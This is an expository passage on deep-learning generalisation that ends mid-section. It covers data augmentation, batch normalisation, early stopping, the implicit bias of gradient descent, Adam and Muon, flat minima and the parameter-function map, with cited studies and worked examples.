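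Vision transformers have less knowledge of images built into their architecture than convolutional networks do, so one might expect them to need augmentation more. Steiner, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2021), in *How to train your ViT?*, trained them with 28 combinations of settings for RandAugment, Mixup, weight decay, dropout and randomly skipped layers. With these techniques, their best models trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million images matched the same models trained without them on ImageNet-21k, a dataset about ten times as large. The baseline also used random crops and flips, so the comparison measures only the effect of the other techniques.

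On ImageNet-21k, the larger dataset, the same techniques often lowered accuracy. With 30 epochs of training, any extra augmentation or regularisation hurt all but the largest models. With 300 epochs, it helped more models but still hurt the smaller ones. Augmentation helped in many more cases than regularisation, which almost always lowered accuracy. These results suggest that altered copies of images make the training task harder, and that a network needs enough weights and training time to benefit from them.

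### Classes that lose accuracy

An augmentation can raise average accuracy while lowering accuracy on some classes. Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022), in *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, studied random resized cropping, which cuts out part of an image and enlarges it. They trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet and lowered the smallest permitted crop from 100 per cent of the image to 8 per cent, averaging 20 runs at each setting. Overall accuracy rose, but accuracy on "barn spider" fell from 68 to 46 per cent and on "academic gown" from 62 to 40. When they reused the networks' features to classify species in another dataset, iNaturalist, accuracy on one class also fell, from 70 to 30 per cent.

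Balestriero and colleagues explain why cropping can harm some classes. If a transformation changes what an image shows but the training label stays the same, a network that fits every copy must learn something false. The amount of cropping that causes this differs between classes. Yet weight decay, which involves no assumptions about images, also harmed some classes. In a statistical test at 95 per cent confidence, cropping failed to improve 4.5 per cent of classes for ResNet-50, compared with 30.3 per cent for weight decay.

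Part of the apparent harm comes from ImageNet's labels. Many photographs fit more than one class, but the original labels accept only one answer. In *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024) rescored ResNet-50 with labels that accept every plausible answer. For the 50 classes that strong cropping hurt most, the average accuracy loss shrank from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, and accuracy on barn spiders was highest under the strongest cropping. However, 37 classes lost more than 4 per cent, compared with 83 under the original labels.

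Some of the remaining losses occur because cropping makes one class look like another. A small crop of a car may show only a wheel, so the network learns to label wheels as "car", and accuracy on the "wheel" class falls. Balestriero and colleagues had tried turning augmentation off for only the harmed classes, but this did not help. Kirichenko and colleagues instead changed the augmentation of classes that the network had begun to predict too often, such as "car", and accuracy on the harmed classes rose by 2.5 per cent.

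## Batch normalisation and early stopping

Zhang and colleagues also tested batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network during training, and early stopping, which ends training before the network has fitted its data as closely as it could. They called both practices implicit regularisers, although people adopt them deliberately.

The stricter definitions of implicit and explicit regularisation classify batch normalisation and early stopping in opposite ways. Under Hernández-García and König's definition, batch normalisation is implicit because its inventors mainly wanted faster training, while early stopping looks explicit because its only purpose is to limit fitting. Under Wei and colleagues' criterion, early stopping is implicit because it does not change the training objective, while batch normalisation has an explicit effect because its noise changes the average objective.

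### How an image's output depends on its batch

Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, introduced the technique. Let $x_1, \dots, x_m$ be the values of one unit on the $m$ images in a batch, with mean $\mu_B$ and variance $\sigma_B^2$. A batch normalisation layer replaces each value with

$$y_i = \gamma\,\frac{x_i - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_B^2 + \epsilon}} + \beta$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. Training sets $\gamma$ and $\beta$, which let the network restore whatever scale and offset it needs. In a convolutional layer, the mean and variance are taken over every position in every image in the batch.

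Suppose a unit has the value 3 on a photograph of a frog, with $\gamma = 1$ and $\beta = 0$. If its values on the other three images in the batch are 1, 2 and 6, the mean is 3 and the frog's normalised value is 0. If the other values are 0, 1 and 0, the mean is 1, the variance is 1.5, and the frog's normalised value is about 1.63. Training reshuffles the images on every pass, so the same photograph produces slightly different values each time. At test time the network uses fixed averages from the training data, so its prediction depends only on the image.

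The noise shrinks as the batch grows. The mean of $M$ independent values has a standard deviation $1/\sqrt{M}$ times that of a single value, which is 18 per cent for a batch of 32 and 3 per cent for a batch of 1,024.

Ioffe and Szegedy already suspected that this noise acted as a regulariser. When they shuffled ImageNet more thoroughly, so that the same images did not always share a batch, validation accuracy rose by about 1 per cent. They also removed dropout from their normalised network without increasing overfitting.

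### The comparison on CIFAR-10

With no explicit regulariser, Zhang and colleagues' small Inception network reached 85.75 per cent test accuracy on CIFAR-10 with batch normalisation and 82.00 per cent without it. Both versions fitted the training set perfectly, whether trained on true or random labels. Batch normalisation therefore did not stop the network memorising, and the network still classified most new images correctly without it.

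The difference of 3.75 points comes from one run of each version. Zhang and colleagues also report one starting learning rate for the small Inception. Batch normalisation makes high learning rates safer, so this rate may have suited the unnormalised version less well.

### Noise as a penalty

One account of why batch normalisation improves test accuracy starts from the noise. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Regularization in Batch Normalization*, analysed a single layer of ReLU units. Averaged over random batches, its loss is approximately

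$$\mathbb{E}[\text{loss}] \approx \text{loss with fixed statistics} + \zeta\gamma^2, \qquad \zeta = \frac{1}{M}\left[\frac{\rho+2}{8}\,I + \frac{\bar s}{2}\right]$$

where $\rho$ is the kurtosis of the unit's values (how heavy their tails are), $I$ is the average squared gradient of the loss with respect to $\gamma$, and $\bar s$ is a number between 0 and 1 that is larger for units with larger outputs. The $I$ term comes from noise in the batch's standard deviation and the $\bar s$ term from noise in its mean. Luo and colleagues call the penalty "gamma decay". It works like weight decay on $\gamma$, except that the data determine its strength, and doubling the batch size halves it.

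In a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10, raising the batch size from 128 to 1,024 and the learning rate in proportion lowered validation accuracy and widened the gap between training and validation loss. Adding dropout at a rate of 0.1 recovered much of the lost accuracy. Another version computed the normalisation statistics from 10,000 training images, which removes most of the noise, and added gamma decay as an explicit penalty. It did better than ordinary batch normalisation.

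In another experiment, they trained a network with batch normalisation until it converged, built the batch-normalisation rescaling into its weights, and continued training with plain SGD at a low learning rate. The training loss fell further, but the validation loss rose. Batch normalisation had evidently been preventing the network from fitting its training data more closely.

### A smoother loss

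On the rival account, batch normalisation mainly makes the loss easier to minimise. Ioffe and Szegedy argued that it does this by keeping each layer's inputs stable, so that the layer doesn't have to keep adjusting to changes in the layers before it. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues tested this explanation in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018) by adding noise, with a mean and variance that changed at every step, after the normalisation layers of a VGG network. The noise made the layers' inputs less stable than in a network without normalisation, but the noisy network trained almost as well as the ordinary normalised one.

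Santurkar and colleagues argue instead that normalisation makes the loss smoother. Let $y$ be the vector of a unit's $m$ values in a batch before normalisation, $\hat y$ the vector after it, and $g$ the gradient of the loss with respect to $y$ in an identical network without normalisation. With normalisation, the gradient $\hat g$ satisfies

$$\lVert \hat g\rVert^2 \le \frac{\gamma^2}{\sigma_B^2}\left(\lVert g\rVert^2 - \frac{1}{m}\langle \mathbf{1}, g\rangle^2 - \frac{1}{m}\langle \hat y, g\rangle^2\right)$$

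Adding the same number to all $m$ values, or stretching them about their mean, leaves the normalised values unchanged. The loss therefore can't change in either of these directions, and the two subtracted terms remove the gradient's components along them. In the VGG network, the gradient also changed much less over the length of a step, by a factor of nearly 100 early in training, so larger steps were safe.

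The VGG network reached 83 per cent test accuracy on CIFAR-10 with batch normalisation and 80 per cent without it. With data augmentation, the figures were 92 and 88 per cent. Santurkar and colleagues only conjecture that a smoother loss leads training to flatter minima, which may generalise better.

In *Understanding Batch Normalization*, Bjorck, Gomes and colleagues (2018) link the two accounts by proposing that batch normalisation mainly permits larger learning rates, which cause both the faster training and the better generalisation. Ioffe and Szegedy's results on ImageNet fit this well. Adding batch normalisation to their Inception network more than halved the number of steps needed to reach 72.2 per cent validation accuracy, but raised its best accuracy only to 72.7 per cent. With several other changes to training, the best accuracy was 73.0 per cent at five times the original learning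 rate and 74.8 per cent at 30 times.

### Stable training without batch noise

A network that trains stably without batch statistics can help to test whether batch normalisation is beneficial only because it makes optimisation easier. If so, that network should do as well on new images as a normalised one.

Zhang, Dauphin and Ma (2019), in *Fixup Initialization*, built one by changing the starting weights. A residual network consists of blocks that each add the output of a small branch of layers to their input. With standard starting weights and no normalisation, each block roughly doubles the variance of the signal, so 16 blocks multiply it by about 65,000 and the gradients explode. Fixup sets the last layer of every branch to zero and multiplies the starting weights of the branch's other layers by

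$$L^{-1/(2m-2)}$$

where $L$ is the number of branches and $m$ is now the number of layers in each. For ResNet-50, which has 16 branches of three layers, the factor is 0.5. Fixup also adds a few trainable multipliers and offsets. With it, a network of 10,000 layers trained at the usual learning rate and matched batch normalisation after one pass through CIFAR-10.

These are the test errors of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, in per cent:

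| Method | Without Mixup | With Mixup |
|---|---|---|
| Batch normalisation | 23.6 | 23.3 |
| Fixup, no normalisation | 27.6 | 24.0 |
| Group normalisation | not given | 23.9 |

The Fixup networks had significantly lower training error than the batch-normalised ones but higher test error, so the problem was overfitting rather than poor optimisation. Mixup, an augmentation that blends pairs of images, lowered test error by 3.6 points with Fixup but by only 0.3 with batch normalisation. Fixup also worked best with a much stronger Mixup setting (0.7, against 0.2 for batch normalisation). Batch normalisation evidently had a regularising effect that another regulariser could mostly provide.

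This is the best evidence that regularisation is a separate part of the benefit. The table doesn't show that noise is the cause, but group normalisation matched Fixup, and it has no batch noise because it computes its statistics within each image. Easier optimisation also matters. In an earlier study, a ResNet-50 with standard starting weights and no normalisation had a test error of 31.5 per cent, nearly 4 points worse than Fixup alone.

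In *High-Performance Large-Scale Image Recognition Without Normalization*, Brock, De and colleagues (2021) list both effects among the benefits that a replacement for batch normalisation must supply. Their earlier unnormalised ResNets matched batch-normalised ones on ImageNet at a batch size of 1,024, but only with added dropout and random skipping of layers. The unnormalised networks did better with very small batches and worse with batches of 4,096 or more.

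To fix the problem with large batches, Brock and colleagues limited the size of each unit's gradient to a set fraction of the norm of its weights. Their largest network reached 86.5 per cent on ImageNet, a record at the time for training without extra data. An image network can therefore reach the highest accuracy without batch statistics. This one was trained with strong augmentation and other regularisers, so the result doesn't show that the same accuracy is possible without regularisation.

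### Replacing layer normalisation

Vision transformers normally use layer normalisation, which computes a mean and variance within each patch of a single image. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers without Normalization*, replaced it with

$$\text{DyT}(x) = \gamma\tanh(\alpha x) + \beta$$

where $\alpha$ is a single trainable number per layer. This function squashes extreme values, as layer normalisation does in practice, but computes no statistics. On ImageNet, the transformer ViT-B scored 82.5 per cent with it and 82.3 with layer normalisation, and the larger ViT-L scored 83.6 and 83.1. Without the squashing, training diverged.

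The result doesn't test the noise account, because layer normalisation already treated each image separately, although it is sometimes read as evidence about normalisation in general. In preliminary experiments, DyT also worked poorly as a replacement for batch normalisation in ResNets. Fixup doesn't carry over easily to transformers either. In the tests of Zhu and colleagues, ViT-B with Fixup scored only 77.2 per cent, even after a search for a suitable learning rate.

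In *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) searched for a better function and chose Derf, which is the error function, a similar S-shaped curve, with a trainable shift. With Derf, ViT-B scored 82.8 per cent, although its training loss was slightly higher than with layer normalisation (0.268 against 0.262). Training loss was higher with Derf in all ten models they compared. They suggest that a fixed curve overfits less because it can't adapt to the statistics of the values passing through it.

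This is the reverse of the Fixup result, where removing normalisation lowered the training error and raised the test error. So normalisation itself doesn't seem to be a regulariser, and the effect in ResNets probably comes from the batch statistics. Normalisation still makes training more robust. *Subcritical Signal Propagation at Initialization in Normalization-Free Transformers* (2026) reports that on CIFAR-100, vision transformers with Derf were more sensitive to depth and to the scale of the starting weights than those with layer normalisation.

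### Early stopping on ImageNet and CIFAR-10

Early stopping means checking the network on held-out images during training and keeping the weights that score best. Zhang and colleagues did not stop their runs early, but they recorded the best test accuracy each run reached. Without explicit regularisers, Inception V3 peaked at 63.16 per cent on ImageNet and ended at 59.80. With only weight decay, it peaked at 72.57 and ended at 67.18.

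At its peak, the unregularised Inception had a top-5 accuracy of 84.49 per cent, narrowly beating the 2012 AlexNet, although its final accuracy was lower than AlexNet's. The benefit of weight decay is also larger at the peaks, at 9.4 points instead of 7.4 at the end of training.

Zhang and colleagues warn that these are only potential gains, because they chose the peaks on the same images that they used to report accuracy. A rigorous figure would need a second set of held-out images. With 50,000 test images and 1,000 checks during training, the finite-class bound implies, with 95 per cent confidence, that no check overstates the true accuracy by more than about 1 percentage point. Choosing the best check therefore can't account for gains of 3.4 and 5.4 points, though it may have inflated them a little.

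Early stopping offered no benefit on CIFAR-10, where the networks generalised about as well at the end of training as at any earlier point, so it is not necessary for good generalisation either. But it would keep the generalisation gap small on random labels, which weight decay and dropout at their usual strengths did not do for Inception. Accuracy on held-out images with random labels never rises above chance, so a rule that stops training when held-out accuracy fails to improve would end the run before the network had memorised much.

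### Why stopping early helps with noisy labels

A linear model trained by gradient descent on squared error, starting from zero weights, shows why label noise matters. Consider one of the principal directions of the loss, with curvature $\lambda$. After $t$ steps with learning rate $\eta$, the weight in that direction has covered a fraction

$$s = 1 - (1 - \eta\lambda)^t$$

of the distance to the value that fits the training data best. That value is the true weight $\theta$ plus an error caused by noise in the labels. If the noise has variance $\sigma^2$ and there are $n$ examples, the error has variance $\sigma^2/n\lambda$. The expected squared error of the weight after $t$ steps is then

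$$(1-s)^2\theta^2 + s^2\,\frac{\sigma^2}{n\lambda}$$

The first term falls during training and the second rises. With clean labels the second term is zero, and longer training only helps. With noisy labels, the total is lowest at

$$s = \frac{\theta^2}{\theta^2 + \sigma^2/n\lambda}$$

which is before the fit is complete.

Directions with low curvature are the slowest to fit and the most affected by noise, so stopping early removes most of the noise where it is largest. Suppose $\eta\lambda$ is 0.5 in one direction and 0.01 in another. After ten steps, the first weight has covered 99.9 per cent of the distance to its final value and the second only 9.6 per cent. At the end of training, the variance due to noise would be 50 times as large in the second weight as in the first. Stopping after ten steps leaves less than 1 per cent of the second weight's variance.

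Deep networks, like linear models, tend to learn shared patterns before they fit noise, which is why validation accuracy peaked early when Arpit and colleagues trained on corrupted labels. Zhang and colleagues saw no such peak on CIFAR-10, perhaps because its original labels are mostly correct. Ambiguous labels in ImageNet could act like label noise, though Zhang and colleagues did not test that explanation.

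In the linear model, more data reduces the effect of label noise and moves the best stopping point closer to a complete fit. Attri and Guth's 2026 timings suggest that memorisation also takes more steps on larger datasets. By their formula, a network needs about 24 more passes to fit random labels than true ones, almost regardless of training set size. The difference is about 300,000 image presentations with 12,500 images and 1.2 million with 50,000, so the time available for stopping grows roughly in proportion to the data. This estimate is indirect, because each of their networks trained on either all true or all random labels. In a dataset with a few wrong labels, the network might begin to fit them earlier or later.

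## The bias of gradient descent

An overparameterised network has many weight settings that fit its training data perfectly, and some of them predict new images very badly. The small Inception network could fit 50,000 random labels, so it could presumably also fit CIFAR-10's true training labels together with random labels for the 10,000 test images. It would then have no training errors and a test error of about 90 per cent. Ordinary training finds weights that predict the test images much better, although their training error is no lower.

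Neyshabur and colleagues suggested in 2014 that the optimiser determines which of several equally well-fitting models is learned. Such a preference is called an implicit bias when it comes from the optimiser or the architecture rather than from an added penalty. The bias can be worked out exactly for gradient descent on a linear model.

### The least-norm solution

A linear model predicts $w \cdot x$. Let $X$ be the matrix with one training input per row, and $y$ the list of targets. If there are more weights than examples and the inputs are linearly independent, infinitely many weight vectors satisfy $Xw = y$. Zhang and colleagues ask which of them SGD finds. Its update is

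$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta_t e_t x_{i_t}$$

where $x_{i_t}$ is the example used at step $t$ and $e_t$ is the prediction error on it. Every update adds a multiple of a training input. If the weights start at zero, they therefore always have the form $w = X^\top\alpha$ for some list of coefficients $\alpha$. If they also fit the data, then

$$XX^\top\alpha = y$$

which has exactly one solution.

This solution has the smallest norm of all those that fit. Any other can be written as $w + v$ with $Xv = 0$, and $v$ is at right angles to $w$ because $w \cdot v = \alpha^\top X v = 0$. By Pythagoras' theorem, $\lVert w + v\rVert^2 = \lVert w\rVert^2 + \lVert v\rVert^2$, so any nonzero $v$ increases the norm.

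Take a single example, $x = (3, 4)$ with target 25, and a learning rate of 0.02. From zero weights the error is $-25$, so the first step moves the weights to $(1.5, 2)$. The output is now 12.5, and the next step moves the weights to $(2.25, 3)$. Each step halves the error, and the weights approach $(3, 4)$, which has norm 5. The weights $(25/3, 0)$ also give an output of 25, but their norm is 8.3. The two solutions give different predictions on new inputs such as $(0, 1)$, where the first predicts 4 and the second predicts 0.

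The solution gradient descent reaches depends on where it starts. From $(16/3, -4)$, which is at right angles to $x$, it adds the same multiples of $x$ and ends at $(25/3, 0)$. Gradient descent never changes the part of the weights that the training data do not constrain, so it finds the least-norm solution only if that part starts at zero.

### Fitting images with the least-norm rule

The equation $XX^\top\alpha = y$ depends on the inputs only through their dot products. Replacing these with another measure of similarity, called a kernel, gives the least-norm solution for a linear model on transformed inputs. Zhang and colleagues solved the equation directly for MNIST with a Gaussian kernel, which is larger for two images whose pixel values are closer. The matrix took up 30 gigabytes, but a computer with 24 cores solved the system in under three minutes.

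With no regularisation, the solution had a test error of 1.2 per cent. A Gabor wavelet transform, which detects edges of different sizes and orientations, lowered this to 0.6 per cent. On CIFAR-10, the error was 46 per cent with a Gaussian kernel on raw pixels and 17 per cent with the linear model on random convolutional filters. The small AlexNet, with all its layers trained but no regulariser, had an error of 24 per cent.

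The least-norm solution can thus predict well, but the rule is the same for raw pixels and convolutional features, so the difference between 46 and 17 per cent comes from the features.

Preprocessing MNIST with a Gabor transform nearly doubled the norm of the solution but halved its error. Zhang and colleagues therefore conclude that minimum norm is "only a very small piece of the generalization story".

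The counterexample compares norms across different features, and these norms are not on a common scale. Multiplying every feature by ten makes the fitting weights ten times smaller without changing any predictions. The norm is more informative when the features are fixed. Zhang and colleagues note that solutions built to generalise badly, such as those that also fit random labels on the test images, have much larger norms than the least-norm solution.

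### Classification and the largest margin

If a linear classifier trained with cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, gets every training example right, its weights keep growing without limit, so they have no final norm to compare. However, the classifier's predictions depend only on the direction of the weights, which can converge.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, found the limiting direction for two classes that a linear classifier can separate. With labels $y_n = \pm 1$ and a small enough learning rate, the weights after $t$ steps are

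$$w(t) = \hat w \log t + \rho(t)$$

where $\hat w$ is the shortest vector with $y_n \hat w \cdot x_n \ge 1$ for every training example, and $\rho(t)$ grows much more slowly than $\log t$. The direction of $\hat w$ gives the maximum-margin separator, the boundary that lies as far as possible from the nearest training points. A support vector machine computes the same boundary by design.

The reason is easiest to see with the exponential loss, where example $n$ enters the gradient with weight $e^{-y_n w \cdot x_n}$. If $y_n w \cdot x_n$ is 10 for one example and 20 for another, the first counts about 22,000 times as much. As the weights grow, only the examples nearest the boundary still influence the direction of $w$. The starting weights become negligible, so the limiting direction doesn't depend on them, unlike in the least-norm case.

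Gradient descent converges to the limiting direction very slowly. For almost all datasets, the distance from that direction shrinks like $1/\log t$, so halving it requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. The training loss falls much faster, like $1/t$. The margin can therefore keep improving long after the training error has reached zero.

Soudry and colleagues illustrate this with a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 without regularisation. Between epochs 400 and 4,000, validation error fell from 9.1 to 8.9 per cent, while validation loss rose from 0.77 to 1.18. Growing weights make the network more confident, which raises the loss on the images it still misclassifies. Early stopping should therefore be based on validation error instead of loss. But the 0.2-point improvement is small, and most of the total fall in validation error came earlier,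 while the network was still making training errors.

The theorems are weaker for deep networks. Soudry and colleagues' result covers a deep ReLU network only if training changes a single layer and, from some point on, no unit switches on or off for any training example. *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019) removes both restrictions. It covers homogeneous networks, such as ReLU networks without offsets, in which multiplying all the weights by $c$ multiplies the output by a fixed power of $c$. Lyu and Li prove that once the training loss is low enough, a smoothed version of the margin, adjusted for the size of the weights, keeps increasing and converges to the value at a KKT point of the maximum-margin problem. A KKT point satisfies the first-order conditions for an optimum but need not have the largest possible margin.

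*Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (Cai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) extends these results to many networks that are only nearly homogeneous, including ones with residual connections. It too assumes the training loss is already small. None of these results describes how training reaches a low loss, or which KKT point it then approaches. The theorems also concern the size of the weights, and Soudry and colleagues say it is unclear in general what that implies about the function a network computes.

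The margin theorems also hold for random labels. Gradient descent enlarges the margin in both runs of the random-label experiment, so this bias alone can't explain why only one of the networks generalises. But Bartlett and colleagues found that networks reach clearly smaller margins with random labels, after dividing by their measure of complexity. An explanation based on margins must therefore also account for why true labels on photographs allow large ones.

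### Flat minima

Another proposal is that the optimiser favours flat minima, where the loss stays low over a wide region of weight settings. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) traces the idea to Hochreiter and Schmidhuber in 1997. Weights at a flat minimum need less precision, so they take fewer bits to describe, and a model with a short description should overfit less.

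Gradient descent can't settle in a minimum that is too sharp for its learning rate $\eta$. Near a minimum, in a direction where the loss has curvature $\lambda$, each step multiplies the displacement from the minimum by $1 - \eta\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is above $2/\eta$, every step overshoots and ends further away than it began. With a learning rate of 0.1, the limit is a curvature of 20.

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that networks train at this limit. With full-batch gradient descent, the largest curvature in any direction, called the sharpness, typically rises to about $2/\eta$ and then stays there, so a larger learning rate leads to flatter regions. The path of the weights closely resembles that of gradient descent with tiny steps on a loss that also penalises curvature.

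Small batches appear to do the same. *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Johannsen, 2026) reports experiments in which large-batch training ended with 11.8 times the sharpness of small-batch training and generalised worse by 1.61 percentage points. This is a correlation, since changing the batch size also changes much else about training.

Dinh and colleagues object that networks computing the same function can differ in sharpness. Multiplying the weights of a ReLU layer by a positive $\alpha$ and dividing those of the next layer by $\alpha$ leaves every output unchanged. Take a network with one hidden unit, $f(x) = \theta_2 \max\{\theta_1 x, 0\}$, trained to output 1 at $x = 1$ with loss $\frac12(f(1) - 1)^2$. Any positive weights with $\theta_1\theta_2 = 1$ fit, and the sharpness there is $\theta_1^2 + \theta_2^2$. It is 2 at $(1, 1)$ and about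 100 at $(10, 0.1)$, though the function is the same. Rescaling can therefore make a minimum arbitrarily sharp without affecting how well the network generalises. If flatness instead means the volume of the connected region with nearly the same loss, rescaling makes that volume infinite at every minimum, so it cannot distinguish between them.

This rules out sharpness, measured in the raw weights, as an explanation by itself. Avoiding sharp regions can still affect which functions training finds, because a limit on sharpness excludes any function whose flattest setting of the weights is too sharp. If the target in the toy network is $c$ instead of 1, then $\theta_1\theta_2 = c$ and the sharpness is at least $2c$, however $c$ is split between the two weights. With a learning rate of 0.1, gradient descent can't settle on any solution with $c$ above 10.

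Researchers later designed measures of flatness that this kind of rescaling can't change. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, applied two of them to ResNets, VGG networks and vision transformers trained on CIFAR and TinyImageNet. Among networks trained without regularisation, those with flatter minima tended to have smaller generalisation gaps. But weight decay, data augmentation and SAM, an optimiser designed to seek flat minima, often led to sharper minima and better generalisation. So even with these measures, flatness does not reliably show which of two differently trained networks generalises better.

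Flatness can't explain the linear case either. Zhang and colleagues note that with squared error, the curvature is the same at every solution. The loss is equally flat at the weights $(3, 4)$ and $(25/3, 0)$, but gradient descent from zero converges to the first.

### Training without random batches

Many researchers attributed SGD's good generalisation to the noise from its random batches. Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, tested this by training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with the gradient of all 50,000 images at every step. At first they kept weight decay and random augmentation on. Batch normalisation used fixed blocks of images, so it added no randomness. These are the validation accuracies in per cent, with each full-batch row after the first adding to the one above:

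| Training | Passes | Steps | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD, batches of 128 | 300 | 117,000 | 95.70 |
| Full batch, SGD's settings | 300 | 300 | 75.42 |
| Longer training, gentler learning-rate schedule | 3,000 | 3,000 | 87.36 |
| Gradient clipping | 3,000 | 3,000 | 93.85 |
| Gradient penalty, higher learning rate | 3,000 | 3,000 | 95.68 |

Clipping limits the length of each step. This kept sudden spikes in the loss from disrupting training much and brought the training loss close to SGD's. Most of the original 20-point deficit therefore came from failing to minimise the loss rather than from which minimum the optimiser tends to reach.

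The gradient penalty in the last row replaces a bias that theory attributes to SGD. Because its steps have a finite size, SGD with batches $B$ approximately follows the gradient of

$$L(w) + \frac{\eta}{4|\mathcal{B}|}\sum_{B \in \mathcal{B}} \lVert \nabla L_B(w)\rVert^2$$

where $L_B$ is the loss on batch $B$ and $|\mathcal{B}|$ is the number of batches. The extra term favours weights at which the gradient is small on every batch separately, and not just on average. Geiping and colleagues added it to the full-batch loss explicitly. When they added it to ordinary SGD, accuracy hardly changed (95.81 per cent), as one would expect if SGD already had this bias. Simple random noise was no substitute. Adding it to the original full-batch gradients lowered accuracy to 61.41 per cent.

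Random augmentation is also a source of noise, so Geiping and colleagues removed it. The full-batch method then scored 89.17 per cent, against 84.32 for SGD with its default settings and 90.07 for SGD retuned for this case. Finally, they made ten randomly altered copies of every image before training and kept them fixed. The full-batch method reached 95.11 per cent on this enlarged dataset, with no randomness after the choice of starting weights.

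Random batches are thus not necessary for good generalisation on CIFAR-10, and the same method worked for several larger networks. The best full-batch runs added a version of SGD's bias back as a penalty, so the experiment does not show that this bias is irrelevant. But without the penalty, accuracy was less than 2 points below SGD's. If the bias from small batches adds only that much accuracy, it is not the main reason these networks generalise. Full-batch gradient descent still has its own biases, including biases towards large margins and limited sharpness.

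### Adam and Muon

The solution that training reaches depends on the optimiser. Adam rescales each weight's gradient, so the weights tend to move at about the same speed. On the example $x = (3, 4)$ with target 25, starting from zero, Adam moves both weights equally and reaches $(25/7, 25/7)$, or about $(3.57, 3.57)$. This solution minimises the max norm, which is the size of the largest weight, instead of the Euclidean norm, so it is slightly longer than $(3, 4)$ but its largest weight is smaller.

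The example leaves out the small constant $\epsilon$ that practical versions of Adam add to the divisor to prevent division by zero. Fan and Szepesvári (2026), in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, show that this constant eventually changes which margin Adam maximises. As the loss falls, the gradients become much smaller than $\epsilon$, and Adam's steps turn into ordinary gradient steps. The classifier first nearly maximises the margin relative to the max norm, and much later the Euclidean margin. If the learning rate falls like $1/\sqrt{t}$, the switch to gradient steps happens after on the order of $(\ln(1/\epsilon))^2$ updates, which is about 340 for the common choice $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$. Getting close to the largest Euclidean margin takes a number of steps that grows as a power of $1/\epsilon$, so most training would end long before then. Depending on the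 data, the late move towards the Euclidean margin can improve or worsen predictions on new examples.

Batch size also matters. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) constructs datasets on which Adam, using one example per step, converges to the solution with the largest Euclidean margin even without $\epsilon$.

In deep networks, Adam's bias also depends on the learning-rate schedule. *Watch Your Step* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) studies full-batch Adam without $\epsilon$ on homogeneous networks of $L$ layers, with a learning rate proportional to $t^{a}$. If $a$ is below $1/L - 1$, Adam favours a large margin relative to the max norm. If $a$ is above $1/L - 1/2$, Adam's bias in deep linear networks does not correspond to minimising any norm, and the final direction can depend on the starting weights. For ten layers these thresholds are $-0.9$ and $-0.4$, so a constant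 learning rate ($a = 0$) falls in the second range. Adam at commonly used settings therefore has no general rule like "gradient descent finds the largest Euclidean margin".

Muon, a newer optimiser used to train the language model DeepSeek-V4, treats each layer's weights as a matrix. It sets all non-zero singular values of the usual update to about 1, so the layer changes about equally fast in every direction that the update contains. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) shows that Muon with a decaying learning rate also favours large margins, relative to a norm based on the weight matrices' largest singular values.

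Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) show in *To Use or not to Use Muon* that, in a two-layer linear network with small starting weights, gradient descent learns the components of the task one at a time, strongest first. A simplified version of the Muon optimiser learns them all at the same speed. The researchers also trained convolutional networks on MNIST digits with an extra pixel whose position gave away the class. Muon began to use the pixel earlier than SGD, which relied on the digit's shape for longer. When the researchers made the pixel brighter, it became the stronger feature and SGD learned it first, so Muon did better than SGD on digits without the pixel. Learning the strongest pattern first therefore helps only when that pattern generalises.

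The most direct test by Dragutinović and colleagues used a linear network with seven kinds of input and seven kinds of output, all connected through one shared layer. The task was the same for every pairing, but training covered only 14 of the 49. Both SGD and simplified Muon fitted these perfectly. The network trained with SGD also gave correct answers for the other 35 pairings, while the one trained with simplified Muon had memorised the training pairings separately and failed on new ones. In this test, the optimiser alone determined whether the network generalised. A small transformer showed a similar difference between SGD and full Muon, but both tasks were artificial, and they did not test whether the choice of optimiser matters as much for photographs.

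## The bias of the architecture

Neyshabur and colleagues assumed in 2014 that most weight settings with zero training error would overfit badly in a large network, so the optimiser has to find the ones that generalise. The rival view is that most weight settings that fit structured data also predict new data well, so almost any method of finding a fit would work. Chiang, Ni and colleagues tested this view in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (2023) by training small networks without gradients. They called it the volume hypothesis, a name that is still used.

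### From weights to functions

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep Learning Generalizes Because the Parameter-Function Map Is Biased Towards Simple Functions*, define the parameter-function map. It takes each weight setting $\theta$ to the function $f_\theta$ that the network computes with those weights. The parameter volume of a function $f$ is the share of all weight settings that produce it:

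$$P(f) = \Pr_\theta[f_\theta = f]$$

The share depends on how one draws the weights, since no uniform distribution exists over an unbounded range. Researchers mostly draw them from a Gaussian or a bounded uniform distribution, like those used to initialise weights for training.

Choosing weights uniformly at random can make some functions much more likely than others. For example, the network $v\max\{ux, 0\}$, where $u$ and $v$ can each be $-1$, 0 or 1, has nine possible settings. Five of them compute the zero function, because the output is always zero when either weight is 0. The other four each compute a different function. The zero function therefore has a parameter volume of 5/9, and each of the others has 1/9.

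### The counting argument

Suppose a true function generates the labels and a fraction $p$ of weight settings computes it. We draw weight settings at random until one fits all $n$ training examples.

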